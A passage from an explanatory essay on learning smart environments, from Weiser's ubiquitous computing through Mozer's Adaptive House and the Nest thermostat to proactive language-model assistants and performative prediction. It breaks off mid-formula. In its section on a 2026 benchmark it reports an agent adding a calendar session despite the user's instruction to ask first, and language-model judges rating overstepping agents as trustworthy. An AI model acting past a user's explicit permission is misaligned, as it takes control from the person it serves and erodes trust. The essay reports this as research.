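# Smart environments that learn: unplanned outcomes, human choice and legal accountability

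## What a smart environment is, and what ethics and law assume about choice

A smart environment is a place or service that senses the people in it, learns from them and changes its own behaviour accordingly. A home that sets its own heating is the usual example, but offices, shops, roads, electricity grids and online services can work the same way. Engineers have pursued the idea under various names since about 1990, mostly for comfort and efficiency. A system that works out its behaviour on the spot can produce results that no designer planned, and it can do so without any decision by the people it affects. This worries philosophers and lawyers, who came to the idea later, because much of ethics and most of the law of responsibility assume that somebody made a decision.

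A light switch does nothing until someone presses it. A plain thermostat starts the boiler by itself when the air is colder than the dial setting, but anyone who has read the manual knows what it will do at a given temperature. A learning thermostat also follows instructions, but these describe how to work out a heating schedule from what the household does. If the family keeps turning the dial down on Thursday evenings because they are going out, the device may begin lowering the temperature on Thursdays by itself. Nobody at the manufacturer chose that schedule, and the family did not quite choose it either.

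A *specified outcome* is a result that the designers stated or could have worked out from their own instructions before the system ran. Everything a plain thermostat does, apart from faults, is a specified outcome. The designers of the learning thermostat specified an aim and a method, but the cold Thursdays resulted from one household's records.

### From vanishing computers to self-managing ones

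The oldest version of the idea, ubiquitous computing, did not involve machines that learn. In *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991), Mark Weiser observed that people stop noticing whatever they have learned to use well, as when they take in a street sign without being aware of reading it. He wanted computers to become just as unnoticeable, as electric motors already had. A single engine once drove a whole workshop through shafts and pulleys, but the car manual he consulted listed 22 motors, which drivers use without thinking about them. Weiser expected hundreds of computers in a room and thought they could be fairly simple. He wrote that a computer that detects only which room it is in can adapt usefully "without requiring even a hint of artificial intelligence". At Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where he worked, badges that broadcast the wearer's identity already opened doors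 and forwarded telephone calls.

Weiser illustrated this with a day in the life of a woman called Sal. Her alarm clock detects that she is rolling about before waking and asks, "Coffee?" She mumbles yes. If the clock had brewed the coffee without asking, it would have *pre-empted* her, meaning it would have acted on a prediction of what she would want before she had formed or expressed the intention. Weiser worried instead about surveillance, warning that so many linked sensors could "make totalitarianism up to now seem like sheerest anarchy".

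Ten years later, a group of advisers to the European Commission adopted the idea, called it ambient intelligence, and added much more speculation. Ronan Sleep (2001), in *Ambient Intelligence*, called it essentially an elaboration of Weiser's vision with more stress on social and human factors. The idea had financial backing. According to CORDIS, in *Scenarios for the future set to stimulate interest in FP6*, the Union's next research programme was to give 3.6 billion euros to information technologies, its largest single allocation. To show what the result might feel like, Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues (2001), in *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010*, compiled four stories with the help of 35 experts. In one, a hotel room takes on a guest's "personality" as she walks in, adjusting the temperature, lighting and music to suit her. In another, Dimitrios wears a device that learns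 from his interactions with the world and acts for him. It answers calls in a copy of his voice, tries to put his wife off, and decides for itself whether a stranger asking for help may know his name. Dimitrios had partly programmed it at the start and meant to keep it up to date, but never did.

Ducatel and colleagues saw where this could lead, and one of their conditions for public acceptance was that the off-switch should be within reach. Jose, Rodrigues and Otero (2010), in *Ambient Intelligence*, still described largely the same promise of surroundings that sense what people are doing and respond proactively.

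In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess (2003) of IBM argued that business software had grown so large and interconnected that its architects could no longer anticipate how the parts would interact. They proposed systems modelled on the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate and body temperature without conscious effort. Administrators would state goals, and the system would configure, tune, repair and defend itself as it ran. Each component would have a manager, a program that repeatedly monitors the component, analyses what it finds, plans a change and carries it out. Managers would pursue objectives, such as maximising a utility function (a numerical score of how well things are going), instead of following fixed instructions. Kephart and Chess expected much of the system's behaviour to arise from interactions among components, as an ant colony's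 does from interactions among ants. They conceded that it would be virtually impossible to build a test system as large and complex as the real one.

The outcome here was unplanned because the engineers deliberately gave up specifying outcomes, which they thought was their only option. In a data centre this is mainly a technical risk, because few people live there. It becomes an ethical question when a controller like IBM's runs the kind of room that Ducatel and colleagues imagined and is as well hidden as Weiser had hoped.

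### Machine agency and its levels

Does such a room *act*? That is partly a matter of words, and the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt has supplied the most useful ones. Hildebrandt (2020), in *Smart technologies*, ascribes agency to a thing that can do the following:

- act autonomously;
- perceive changes in its environment and respond to them;
- hold together as one acting unit over a prolonged period;
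- adapt its behaviour to new circumstances.

"Autonomously" means only that a system pursues a goal without its maker intervening. *Machine agency* in this sense does not imply a mind or moral standing.

Hildebrandt puts most weight on the joining of perception to action. A water tap has no agency, because it gives water only when someone opens it. A plain thermostat has a minimal amount, though nobody would call it smart, since it learns nothing from the way people set it. A learning thermostat has more, but it may still fall short on endurance, because its makers need not have built it to assess and repair itself. The definition therefore works better as a scale than as a test. It is also slightly inconsistent, because she grants the plain thermostat minimal agency and then, a paragraph later, says that automation does not imply agency at all. But she is clear enough that a technology has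 more agency of its own the less its developer thought out its adaptive behaviour beforehand.

Hildebrandt marks three levels on that scale. Logic-based systems follow rules that people wrote in advance. A plain thermostat is one example, and a fraud detector that runs on a fixed decision tree of any size is another. Such systems are deterministic and explainable by definition, but she adds that a complicated set of rules can also behave unforeseeably, without any learning, when it meets events its writers did not anticipate.

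Machine-learning systems take in data about their surroundings and get better at a set task by repeatedly finding patterns in those data. Examples include Siri, Alexa, face recognition and the programs that balance loads on an energy network. Multi-agent systems, such as smart homes, combine many programs, which may be rule-based or learning. Each program has its own goal or script, and the behaviour of the whole system emerges from their interaction.

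At this level the surroundings seem to act, and Hildebrandt's comparison of a smart fridge with a smart home shows why. The fridge is an agent *in* the home that a resident can point at, blame or unplug. The smart home consists of the fridge, the heating, the blinds, the lights and whatever else exchanges signals with them, and the resident lives inside it. Suppose the blinds come down at three to keep out the sun, the lights come on because the room is now dark, and a power-saving program then dims them. The resident spends a bright afternoon in half-darkness. No device was set to produce this result, and unplugging any one of them would only produce some other arrangement, so it is natural to say that the house did it.

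Elsewhere, in a chapter on the "Onlife" world, where online and offline life merge, Hildebrandt describes such an environment as simulating agency without being conscious. She also points to an imbalance between it and the people who deal with it. When two people meet, each guesses what the other expects and knows the other is doing the same, which sociologists call double contingency. A smart environment uses large stores of data to infer what the resident will do, but the resident has no such data and no good way of guessing what the environment infers about her.

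### Continuous and immanent

A system operates *continuously* when it makes small adjustments all the time, rather than acting at separate moments when a person is asked to decide. Pressing a light switch is a distinct event, but a learning heating system might shift its target by a fifth of a degree dozens of times a day, with no single shift worth mentioning. Kephart and Chess wanted data centres to work this way, with components that never stopped monitoring and tuning themselves.

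Continuous operation also makes errors hard to see. Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns (2013) argue in *Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation* that when a self-learning system gets something wrong, the error is fed back as data and refines the model, so the notion of a misfire loses its meaning. They exaggerate a little, since a family that wakes up in a freezing house knows the system got something wrong. But the point seems right for small errors, and most of the errors are small.

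The word *immanent* comes from the same article, where Rouvroy and Berns apply it to norms that nobody imposes from outside and that arise, so to speak, from life itself, before any evaluation or debate. If a building manager pins up a notice that the heating goes off at ten, tenants can read it and object that it is unfair to a nurse who comes home at midnight. In another building, the heating might fade at about ten because the records show that most people have gone to bed by then. That norm is just as real and leaves the nurse just as cold, but nobody chose the time or announced it.

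Rouvroy and Berns describe how such norms arise in three steps, which in practice blur together. Machines collect data in bulk, often before anyone knows what it will be used for. Software then searches the data for correlations without starting from a hypothesis. Finally, operators use the correlations to anticipate what individuals will do. Rouvroy and Berns expect this last step to act increasingly on people's surroundings and less on people themselves, making disobedience unlikely without anyone having to forbid it. They call the whole arrangement algorithmic governmentality and contrast it with older statistics, which measured each person against an average. People can dispute the conventions that determine what an average counts and whom it groups together, but a profile rests on shifting correlations that refer to no general norm, so it is much less obvious what a person who dislikes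 it should dispute.

An immanent norm still depends on design. Rouvroy and Berns say explicitly that even "autonomous" machines depend on their initial design and carry their designers' expectations; the norms only *seem* to arise directly from reality. In the nurse's building, somebody decided where to put the sensors and that a lower gas bill would count as success. Nobody chose ten o'clock, but much of the argument about blame depends on the difference between choosing an outcome and choosing the design that produced it.

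### The ordinary picture

By contrast, a simple view of choice assumes that a person has an occasion to choose, knows about the options and can give reasons. Sal's coffee fits this view well enough, even though she is half asleep. The clock asks whether she wants coffee, she can say yes or no, and she could explain her answer. If the machine skipped the question and relied only on her rolling in bed, she would still get coffee that she probably wanted, but she would have no occasion to choose and no chance to say no.

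Even without smart machines, the reasons people give for their actions are open to doubt. Hildebrandt (2011), in *Autonomic and autonomous 'thinking'*, discusses the view of many cognitive scientists that unconscious processes produce most of what people do. If so, the reasons people give may be a comfortable illusion, and it is hard to say how a person differs from an autonomic computer. Then either criminal law could hold computers liable too, or it should not hold people liable. Hildebrandt rejects this dilemma. She argues that autonomous action depends on an interplay between automatic and conscious thought, and that this interplay makes it possible to blame a person for a wrong.

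This repair is sensible, because a driver who is asked about a habit of braking late can notice the habit and change it. Adaptive surroundings could do damage here. Hildebrandt fears environments that act on automatic behaviour, below the threshold of awareness, and make people nice or horrible without their knowing why. Such people could not give true reasons for their behaviour if asked, and Rouvroy has built a larger argument about reasoning itself on that possibility.

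In the ordinary case of legal accountability, an identifiable person did something that a court can judge against some standard, and it caused foreseeable harm. If a plumber leaves a boiler flue loose and the fumes make a tenant ill, each of these elements is easy to identify. Some branches of law require less. Under strict liability, for example, a manufacturer may have to pay without any proof of carelessness. But these are exceptions, and people's sense of who should be held responsible for what tends to follow the ordinary case.

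Suppose a block of flats learns over a winter to run cooler, a fraction of a degree at a time, because hardly anyone complains. One resident, a frail man of eighty-five, never complains, and in February the cold makes him ill. The manufacturer, the installer and the landlord all had some part in this, as did the neighbours, whose habits supplied the data, but no person ever turned his heating down. The designers could certainly foresee that the system would find savings, but it is debatable whether they could foresee this one. If software at the energy company was adjusting the supply at the same time, it is also harder to establish what caused the cold. Lawyers have answers to offer on each of these points, but they have to argue for what was clear in the plumber's case.

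Hildebrandt stresses that the rule of law developed around printed text. A legislature writes a rule, people read and debate it, and a court later interprets it. The delay is useful because it gives people room to contest the rule. They have much less room to contest a norm that no one wrote down and that may change by next week.

### The first joint discussion

Philosophers of law and philosophers of technology first took up this conflict together in Hildebrandt and Rouvroy's essay collection *Law, Human Agency and Autonomic Computing* (2011). The editors' summary describes a new field of inquiry. The book starts from the premise that modern legal systems depend on ideas such as agency, intention and personhood, and that these may become too fragile to mark out the human subject once artificial systems need less and less deliberate human intervention.

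Several contributors to *Law, Human Agency, and Autonomic Computing* were unconvinced, according to Mark Coeckelbergh's (2012) review of the book. Don Ihde began with the Amsterdam urinals that carry a picture of a fly to steer men's behaviour, then argued that autonomic computing did not yet exist and that philosophers should be wary of the hype. Peter-Paul Verbeek, and Jos de Mul with Bibi van den Berg, were unworried because they held that nobody can define human beings apart from their technologies and that human action has always been to some extent under remote control. Jannis Kallinikos thought data processing might enlarge people's capacity to act as easily as erode it. Coeckelbergh found the law rather neglected in the book. He also asked why anyone should discuss autonomic computing at all if it is only a system administrator's fantasy and a picture of a fly raises the same problems.

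The appeal to continuity is a good answer to anyone who thinks that steering people began with software, but a weaker answer to the worry about unplanned outcomes. Somebody put the fly there for a purpose they could state, and it looks the same to every visitor every day, so anyone who resents it can identify what they resent. Ihde's doubt about whether such systems exist was reasonable for IBM's self-managing data centres, but it was already too strong for homes in 2011. Michael Mozer's Adaptive House in Colorado was adjusting its lights to its occupant's habits in the 1990s.

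## How a house learns from the people who live in it

Michael Mozer, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, tested his Adaptive House on himself, in his own home near Boulder. The house was a former three-room school dating from 1905, and a renovation in 1992 had added nearly five miles of cable for collecting sensor data. In *The Neural Network House* (1998), Mozer argued that home automation had never caught on because somebody has to program an automated home, and most people do not even want to program a video recorder. He wanted a house that would program itself by observing its inhabitants. The technology is old now, but Mozer published both his formulas and the prices he put into them, so readers can follow the learning step by step and see where an unplanned result comes from.

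### Putting a price on comfort

A program that Mozer called ACHE, for "adaptive control of home environments", received data from more than 75 sensors. They measured the temperature, noise, movement and brightness in each room and detected whether doors and windows were open. The program could operate 22 banks of lights, six ceiling fans, the furnace, the water heater and two electric heaters. It was meant to anticipate what the inhabitant wanted and to save energy. Mozer pointed out that either aim would have been easy alone, since a program could keep every room at 70°F around the clock or turn everything off.

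To combine the two aims, he expressed both in money. The program looked for the way of running the house that gave the lowest long-run average of

d(x) + e(u)

where x is the state of the house, u is the program's decision, d is the cost of discomfort and e is the cost of energy. The utility bills supply e. Nobody sends a bill for discomfort, so Mozer needed what he called a "misery-to-dollars conversion factor". For lighting he used a flat charge. Mozer, Dodier and colleagues, in *Lessons From An Adaptive House*, a set of lecture slides, put electricity at 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour and discomfort at 1 cent for each light that the inhabitant adjusts by hand.

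Such an adjustment is an *override*, a person's correction of what the system did, and here the system also learns from it. The number of overrides is a *proxy*, a measurable signal that a system optimises in place of what its designers care about. Mozer used it to stand in for comfort, which the program could not measure directly.

For heating, the slides express the discomfort of a cold room as the money value of the work its occupant fails to do. Small departures from the preferred temperature cost nothing. Beyond that margin, the cost grows with the square of the difference, reaching a set number of hours' salary per day at 5°C past the margin. Mozer and colleagues then simulated the heating using eight months of real occupancy records and compared the learning controller with three simpler policies. The table gives the average daily cost of energy and discomfort combined, for two values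 of the number of hours.

| Heating policy | 1 hour's salary | 3 hours' salary |
|---|---|---|
| Learning controller | $6.77 | $7.05 |
| Constant 22.5°C | $7.85 | $7.85 |
| Warm only when someone is home | $7.49 | $8.66 |
| Timetable based on average comings and goings | $8.12 | $9.74 |

The learning controller is cheapest in both columns, though the simulation gave it the advantage of an exact model of how the house warms up and what cold costs. Of the simpler policies, heating the house only when someone is in is cheaper than keeping it constantly warm if a cold day costs an hour's pay, but more expensive if a cold day costs three hours' pay.

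Taken literally, the formula also values the discomfort of a retired person with no salary at zero, though Mozer did not propose applying it that way. He also tried setting the conversion factor over several months from what the inhabitants were willing to pay for gas and electricity, but that depends on how much money they have.

### Lighting a room before anyone enters

The lighting equipment responded slowly, so the program had to act early. Four times a second, a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights, took in 107 readings, most of which described recent movement, sound and the state of the doors. It then estimated the chance that someone would enter each of eight zones in the house within the next two seconds. The light may therefore come on before a person reaches for the switch, which is the mildest form of pre-emption.

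The network learned without a human teacher, because another part of the program tracked which zones were occupied and could check each forecast two seconds later. The network retrained after every 200 new misses and false alarms. The tracker followed a human-written rule that a zone stays occupied, even with no movement in it, until something moves in a neighbouring zone that was empty. That way, someone sitting still counted as present.

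Wrong forecasts also had a cost, which the slides list as 0.1 cent for each light that the network wrongly left off or turned on. Mozer's own book chapter on the house lists 1 cent. The tenfold difference suggests that these numbers were matters of judgement.

### A running average for every choice

Once someone was about to enter, the program had to choose among 16 levels of brightness for each bank of lights. Mozer used Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate, Q(x, u), of what it will cost to make decision u in situation x. After each decision the estimate moves part of the way towards what actually happened:

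Q(x, u) ← (1 − α) Q(x, u) + α [c + λ min Q(x′, u′)]

Here c is the cost just incurred, and α, the learning rate, sets how far the estimate moves. The last term is the cheapest option in the next situation, x′, and λ, the discount factor, sets how much that future cost counts. (The slides print a maximum where the formula needs a minimum, since Q is a cost.)

Mozer set λ to zero, so the slip makes no difference in this house. His reason was that lighting decisions have no long-term consequences, because the next decision can completely undo the last one. With a learning rate of 0.3 the rule shrinks to

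Q ← 0.7Q + 0.3c

Each estimate is now a running average of past costs, in which the latest occasion counts for 30 per cent, the one before it for 21 per cent, and earlier ones for progressively less.

The program also had to link each cost to the decision that caused it. If it chose a brightness five times a second, any of hundreds of decisions could have caused a complaint. Mozer therefore had it decide only when something notable happened, such as a person entering a room or a change in the daylight. Any costs that arose before the next such event were attributed to that one decision.

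Mozer describes a typical start. When the inhabitant first enters a room, the program assumes that he has no preference and leaves the light off, because that uses no electricity. He turns it on. On his next visit the program tries the lowest brightness, and each time he turns the light up, it tries a higher level on the following visit. It finds the dimmest level he will accept within three or four visits.

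### When a correction is cheaper than a lamp

The two prices for lighting can produce a seemingly perverse result. This example, which is not Mozer's, simplifies his system by allowing only two settings, off and on. Suppose a bank of lights draws 200 watts and the inhabitant usually spends 15 minutes in the room, so lighting it takes 0.05 kilowatt-hours and costs 0.36 cents. At first the program leaves the lights off. When the inhabitant turns them on, the program records 1 cent of discomfort and raises its estimate of the cost of leaving them off from 0 to 0.3 cents. A second correction raises the estimate to 0.51 cents. That is more than the 0.36 cents for electricity, so from the third visit the program turns the lights on itself.

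Now suppose that he reads there for an hour every evening. Lighting the room uses 0.2 kilowatt-hours and costs 1.44 cents. The estimate for "off" again rises to 0.3, 0.51 and 0.66, and then gradually towards 1. Because it never reaches 1.44, the light never comes on by itself. He switches it on every evening, and the program records one cent of discomfort and treats this as the cheaper outcome. The household saves nothing, because the lamp is still on for the hour.

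All of this depends on whether the program counts the energy used after a correction as a cost of its own decision. If it did, "off" would cost about 2.44 cents and the problem would disappear. But Mozer's formula, read literally, includes only the energy cost of the program's decision u and leaves out whatever the inhabitant then switches on. On that reading, the break-even point is 1 ÷ 7.2, or about 0.14 kilowatt-hours per window, which this bank uses in 42 minutes.

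The house leaves people in the dark if they stay longer than 42 minutes because of two constants, one cent and 7.2 cents, each of which looks reasonable. Nobody chose that threshold, but it is still strictly a specified outcome, because the designers could have calculated it beforehand. They could not have calculated which rooms would end up dark, since that depends on how long a particular person likes to sit in them.

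### Silence as consent

About one time in twenty, the program chose a dimmer setting than the one it rated best. Mozer called this "testing" the inhabitant. If the inhabitant did nothing, the program recorded a lower energy cost and no discomfort. After this had happened enough times, the dimmer setting became the normal one.

His objections did count, but their effect faded unless he repeated them. In another made-up case, level 9 costs 0.36 cents of energy per visit and level 8 costs 0.32. The first time the program tries level 8, the inhabitant turns the light up, and the extra cent raises the estimate for level 8 to 0.62. Each later test he doesn't object to lowers the estimate towards 0.32, and the sixth brings it below the 0.36 for level 9. At one test in twenty visits, that takes about 120 visits.

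There is a decent case for this design, since being asked about the brightness at every doorway would be unbearable, and a person who cannot tell level 8 from level 9 loses nothing when it changes. Mozer was also unusually well placed as a subject, because he knew that the tests were going on and how to object. But the tests only dim the room, and he has to act to make it brighter. The system therefore records the same thing for a contented owner, a guest who puts up with the dim light out of politeness, and someone who would have minded the change if he had noticed it.

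Mozer's chapter reports 24 days of lighting results. Energy costs fell fairly steadily, but discomfort costs fluctuated, partly because a programming error had charged some costs to the wrong decisions. He corrected the error without restarting the experiment, and both costs then settled at a low level. Mozer and colleagues mention about three months of data, logged only between seven in the evening and seven in the morning, and they judged the prototype "on balance a win". Their judgment is believable, though it rests on one house, with the designer living in it. Until the error was corrected, the program learned from the wrong figures, and someone without access to its records would have had trouble telling the fault from a habit it had learned.

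### A house that expected its owner

Mozer found that the system affected his activities as the inhabitant. He reported that he had felt compelled to go home because the house was expecting him. The design had assumed that the program would learn the inhabitant's routine without changing it.

He knew that no one was waiting. But a man who goes home at the predicted hour makes the prediction correct, and the records then contain an accurate forecast with no sign that it influenced his return. Mozer and colleagues list "mutual adaptation" as the last lesson in their slides.

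### The learning thermostat in nineteen households

The Nest thermostat went on sale in October 2011 for $249, when an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40. It was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. It creates a first schedule within about a week and keeps revising it. If its motion sensor detects nobody for about two hours, it treats the home as empty and cuts back the heating or cooling. The manufacturer did not publish the algorithm. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people in 19 households that had installed a Nest, and ten of the households also kept diaries for three weeks.

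Most participants liked the new thermostat, largely because it looked good and they could control it from a phone. One woman had been wearing a sweatshirt indoors in summer because she found her old thermostat too confusing to adjust. Nine participants thought the new device remembered their settings well enough, and many of them kept regular hours or steady temperatures. Eight thought it did not learn well.

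One of the unhappy users had turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter, who was visiting and disliked the heat. The thermostat treated this as a new routine and repeated it. "I feel like I've lost control over it", he said. The Nest inferred too much from a turn of the dial, while Mozer's program had inferred too much from getting no input. Neither system had information about why people acted as they did, and having a guest is a very common reason for changing the heating.

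When the thermostat did something odd, its owners could rarely work out why. A man working at home in Arizona noticed the house getting hot and found it was about 80°F, because the thermostat had wrongly classed the house as empty. He disabled the feature that detects absence, but for the next six hours he still walked past the sensor once an hour to make sure it had detected him. A week later the air conditioning ran all day while he was out, and he regretted disabling the feature.

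Another owner suspected that he had taught the thermostat to stop detecting absences by telling it too often that he was still there. Months later he concluded that it was badly placed to sense movement. A third deleted the one-off changes the device had stored, found that it no longer learned anything, and assumed this was his fault.

Families added another difficulty because the thermostat learned from anyone who adjusted it. One father programmed the schedule by hand because he did not want it to learn from the rest of his family, who he thought set the temperature needlessly high or low. A man was in charge of the thermostat in 18 of the 19 households.

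The participants were also mostly well off and good with technology. They probably coped better than average, which makes their confusion more significant. But this was the first version of the product, and Yang and Newman did not set out to judge whether it succeeded. They did find that many owners could not say whether the product saved energy. In four of the ten diary households, it had at some point failed to detect that everyone was out.

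Later the company added a feature that resembles Mozer's tests, except that the adjustments went steadily in one direction. Nest Labs' *Seasonal Savings* (2013) describes how the feature altered the learned timetable over several weeks to use 5 to 10 per cent less heating and cooling, and adds that customers could change the temperature or the schedule at any time. A gas utility's regulatory filing, SoCalGas' *Advice No. 5028-A*, cites Nest's own analysis of a winter run in Massachusetts, in which participants' settings fell by an average of 1.3°F in three weeks, or about a sixteenth of a degree a day. In this case the company specified the direction of the changes, but not each home's final timetable.

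### Assistants that keep notes

A thermostat can learn only from its dial and motion sensor. By 2026, a resident could tell an assistant built on a language model that his daughter was staying until Sunday and could not stand the heat, and the assistant could store this information.

Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, describe how such a memory can work. They tested their design on simulated household-style robot tasks and online shopping, and illustrate it with a user called Kate who asks for a drink. On the first day the agent finds nothing about drinks in its memory, asks her, and notes that she likes Coke. On the second day it brings her a Coke when she is sleepy. She tells it she prefers tea when sleepy, and it records the exception. On the third day it follows its notes and brings tea, but she now prefers coffee and corrects it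 again.

A note like this is much easier to check than an estimate of 0.62 cents. Kate could read it and see what was wrong. But the note does not determine how the agent will apply it, as the second day shows.

Liang and colleagues also prove a result about when an agent should ask and when it should wait for correction. Suppose that it handles T requests, that the user's preferences change K times, and that a fraction γ of the requests are ambiguous. Before acting on an ambiguous request it may ask up to k questions, each of which divides the remaining possibilities evenly among m answers. The expected number of mistakes is then at most of the order of

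K + γT / mᵏ

With 1,000 requests, five changes of mind, 100 ambiguous requests and two questions with four answers each, this comes to 5 plus about 6, up to a constant factor. Asking questions beforehand shrinks the second term but not the first, because an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask. Without corrections afterwards, its mistakes grow in proportion to the number of requests.

The proof assumes that the user speaks up after the first mistake. If Kate is too tired to argue and drinks the Coke, the memory doesn't change and the agent will bring Coke again.

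*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that makes suggestions without being asked, which the user may accept, reject or ignore. Ignoring a suggestion counts against the assistant, just as rejecting it does. A lack of response would have dimmed the lights in Mozer's house and left Kate's notes unchanged, but here it makes the assistant change how it behaves. The difference is partly justified because a suggestion, unlike a slightly dimmer lamp, invites an answer. Still, someone who doesn't respond to a reminder may have read it and been glad of it.

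The researchers first trained this assistant's small language model on about 100,000 exchanges with 1,000 simulated people. To adapt it to a real person, they measure the difference between the model's internal activity when it processes a description of what the user wants and when it processes the response the user disliked. They then add a multiple of that difference to the model's activity while it composes later responses. The multiple grows with repeated complaints and shrinks when they stop. This method runs on a phone and is easy to reverse, but the assistant keeps no written notes for the user to read.

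Before the initial training, the assistant and the simulated user agreed 14 per cent of the time on whether the assistant should speak. The training raised this to 82 per cent. Xuan and colleagues also ran a study with 34 people, who preferred the personalised responses more often and reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as the assistant adapted. The participants judged illustrated stories about everyday situations, so the study did not test how people respond to living with the assistant at home.

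### What a silent assistant cannot find out

An assistant that acts unasked has to decide at every moment whether to say or do anything. According to *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, the assistant should act only if it estimates that the best thing it could do is worth more than staying silent. The value of staying silent includes the chance to watch a little longer and step in later.

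The assistant cannot learn as much from staying silent as it can from offering help. If it offers to warm the bedroom and the resident says no, it learns from her refusal. If it says nothing, and she would have liked a warm bedroom but did not think to ask, it has nothing to record. Tang and colleagues call this selective feedback. An assistant rewarded for visible acceptances will come to favour offering help when people readily say yes, and may overlook people who would have benefited from help it never offered.

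Mozer's lighting hardly had this problem. Someone in a dark room knows he wants light and turns it on, which gives the program evidence that leaving it off was a mistake. The problem gets worse as assistants take on tasks people would not have thought to request, which are much of the reason for having an assistant that acts unasked.

One remedy is to offer help occasionally even when the system's estimate is against doing so, and observe the response. Mozer's tests worked the same way and had the same drawback of experimenting on the resident. Tang and colleagues accept such exploration only where ethics and safety permit it. They also keep a separate record of what the user has authorised, which only a verified act of consent or withdrawal can change. Under their scheme, accepting every suggestion about the blinds for a year does not give the assistant permission to move them.

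### Timing, permission and trust

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) introduces Proactivity-Gym, which tests some of these decisions in ten scenarios covering research, business, shopping and everyday life. Each scenario runs for seven to ten simulated days. A language model plays one of three versions of the user, which differ in how far they want the agent to go without asking. The agent may quietly prepare something, suggest it, or carry it out. The researchers tested 23 combinations of nine language models and three *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and permissions.

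The best performer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 65.1 out of 100 for finding useful work and doing it properly. It correctly put urgent work first and postponed competing tasks 51.7 per cent of the time, and it matched the user's preference about how far to go 52.4 per cent of the time. Every other model scored below 20 per cent on timing and between 39 and 51 per cent on matching that preference. Random guessing would match the preference a third of the time if the three levels were equally common.

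Competence alone did not seem to make the models more restrained, though newer models may well do better. When the researchers let one model reason for longer, its score for useful work rose from 50.0 to 58.9, while its trust scores levelled off. Language models acting as judges also gave high trust scores to agents that had overstepped, apparently because the work was good.

People were less forgiving when Oh and colleagues asked 30 students and professionals to judge written scenarios, including week-long logs of an agent's behaviour. In one, a user who is taking a language class tells the agent always to get her confirmation before adding a review session to her calendar. It asks first on the second day, but on the fourth it adds a session without asking and tells her afterwards. The session is suitable and she is free at that time, so the only problem is that the agent didn't follow her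 instruction.

Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an agent that had been respecting such wishes overstepped. It rose by 1.27 points when an agent that had overstepped went back to respecting them. Participants who saw an agent behave well, overstep and then behave well again rated its last action 4.71 for appropriateness, but they rated their trust in the agent 3.43, one point lower than at the start.

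Timing mattered even more for whether people wanted help. Only 26.7 per cent of responses accepted correct assistance that competed with what the user was doing, while 97.8 per cent accepted work done overnight even if it needed correcting in the morning. The overnight work in these scenarios was left for users to review at breakfast, whereas a bedroom cooled by two degrees at midnight affects people while they are asleep and cannot override it. The result therefore does not show that people would approve of a house that adjusts itself at night.

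None of these participants was living with the agent. There is much less evidence from real homes, and some of it is anecdotal. In January 2026, one user of Alexa Plus, the language-model version of Amazon's voice assistant, reported that it had switched on a light without being asked. A forgotten routine, a misheard word and a guess based on previous evenings would all have looked the same to the user.

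## How a system changes the people it learns from

Mozer and his house's program formed a *feedback loop* when he began going home because the program had predicted he would. In such a loop, the system acts, people adapt, sensors record their changed behavior, and the system learns from those records as if they showed what people had wanted all along.

Suppose a video service puts a cookery programme at the top of a man's screen. He would otherwise have watched the football, but he watches the programme because it is there, and he likes it. The next day the service recommends two more. By the end of the month he watches cookery most evenings, and the service's profile of him correctly lists cookery as an interest. Its records cannot show whether he already had that interest or developed it because of the recommendations.

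### A thermostat that nobody opposes

Such a loop can go far even when every step is acceptable. In a hypothetical example, a thermostat starts at 21°C and lowers the setting by half a degree each week unless the occupant objects. He objects only when the setting is more than 1°C below what he is used to.

If he stays used to 21°, he accepts 20.5° in the first week and 20° in the second. In the third week he finds 19.5° too cold and turns the setting back up to 20°, where it stays. But people adapt, so suppose that by the end of each week the temperature he is used to has moved halfway to the new setting.

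| Week | New setting | What he is used to | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5° | 21.00° | 0.50° |
| 2 | 20.0° | 20.75° | 0.75° |
| 3 | 19.5° | 20.38° | 0.88° |
| 4 | 19.0° | 19.94° | 0.94° |
| 5 | 18.5° | 19.47° | 0.97° |
| 6 | 18.0° | 18.98° | 0.98° |

Each week half of the old gap remains and the thermostat adds another half degree, so the gap approaches 1° but never exceeds it, and he never objects. After six weeks the room is at 18° and still getting colder. If the thermostat had gone straight from 21° to 18°, he would have objected at once.

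More generally, if the weekly step is s and he closes a fraction a of the gap each week, the gap approaches s/a. He stays silent as long as s/a is no more than his tolerance. Here s/a is 0.5/0.5, or exactly 1. A smaller step makes the gap smaller, so a slower thermostat is harder to notice, even though it eventually reaches the same temperature.

Objecting may not help much either. If he closed only 40 per cent of the gap each week, he would object in the fourth week, when the setting reached 19°. Suppose the thermostat then goes back to 19.5° and tries 19° again a week later. By then he has had another week to get used to the cold, so the gap is only 0.85° and he does not object. His objection has delayed the drop to 19° by one week. For it to do more, the program would have to store it for longer than he takes to adapt.

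As with Mozer's dimming tests, an occupant's silence does not prove that he is content. He may be comfortable and glad of the lower bill, or he may have stopped noticing the cold even though it is still harming him.

### Forecasts that alter what they forecast

Economists studied this problem long before learning thermostats existed. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that statistics and economic theory alone could never forecast an economy, because people would act on any forecast they took seriously and so change the outcome. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), recounts the reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in the 1950s. They showed that at least one forecast will come true even after publication if the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1 and the outcome depends on the forecast without sudden jumps. On a graph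 of outcome against forecast, an unbroken line from the left side of the square to the right side must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome.

The survey shares its main title with the paper that brought the problem into machine learning. Ordinary training looks for the model that makes the smallest average error on data from a fixed source. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, let the source depend on the model. They write D(θ) for the data that arise once a model with parameters θ is in use, and define its *performative risk* as

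PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z from D(θ)

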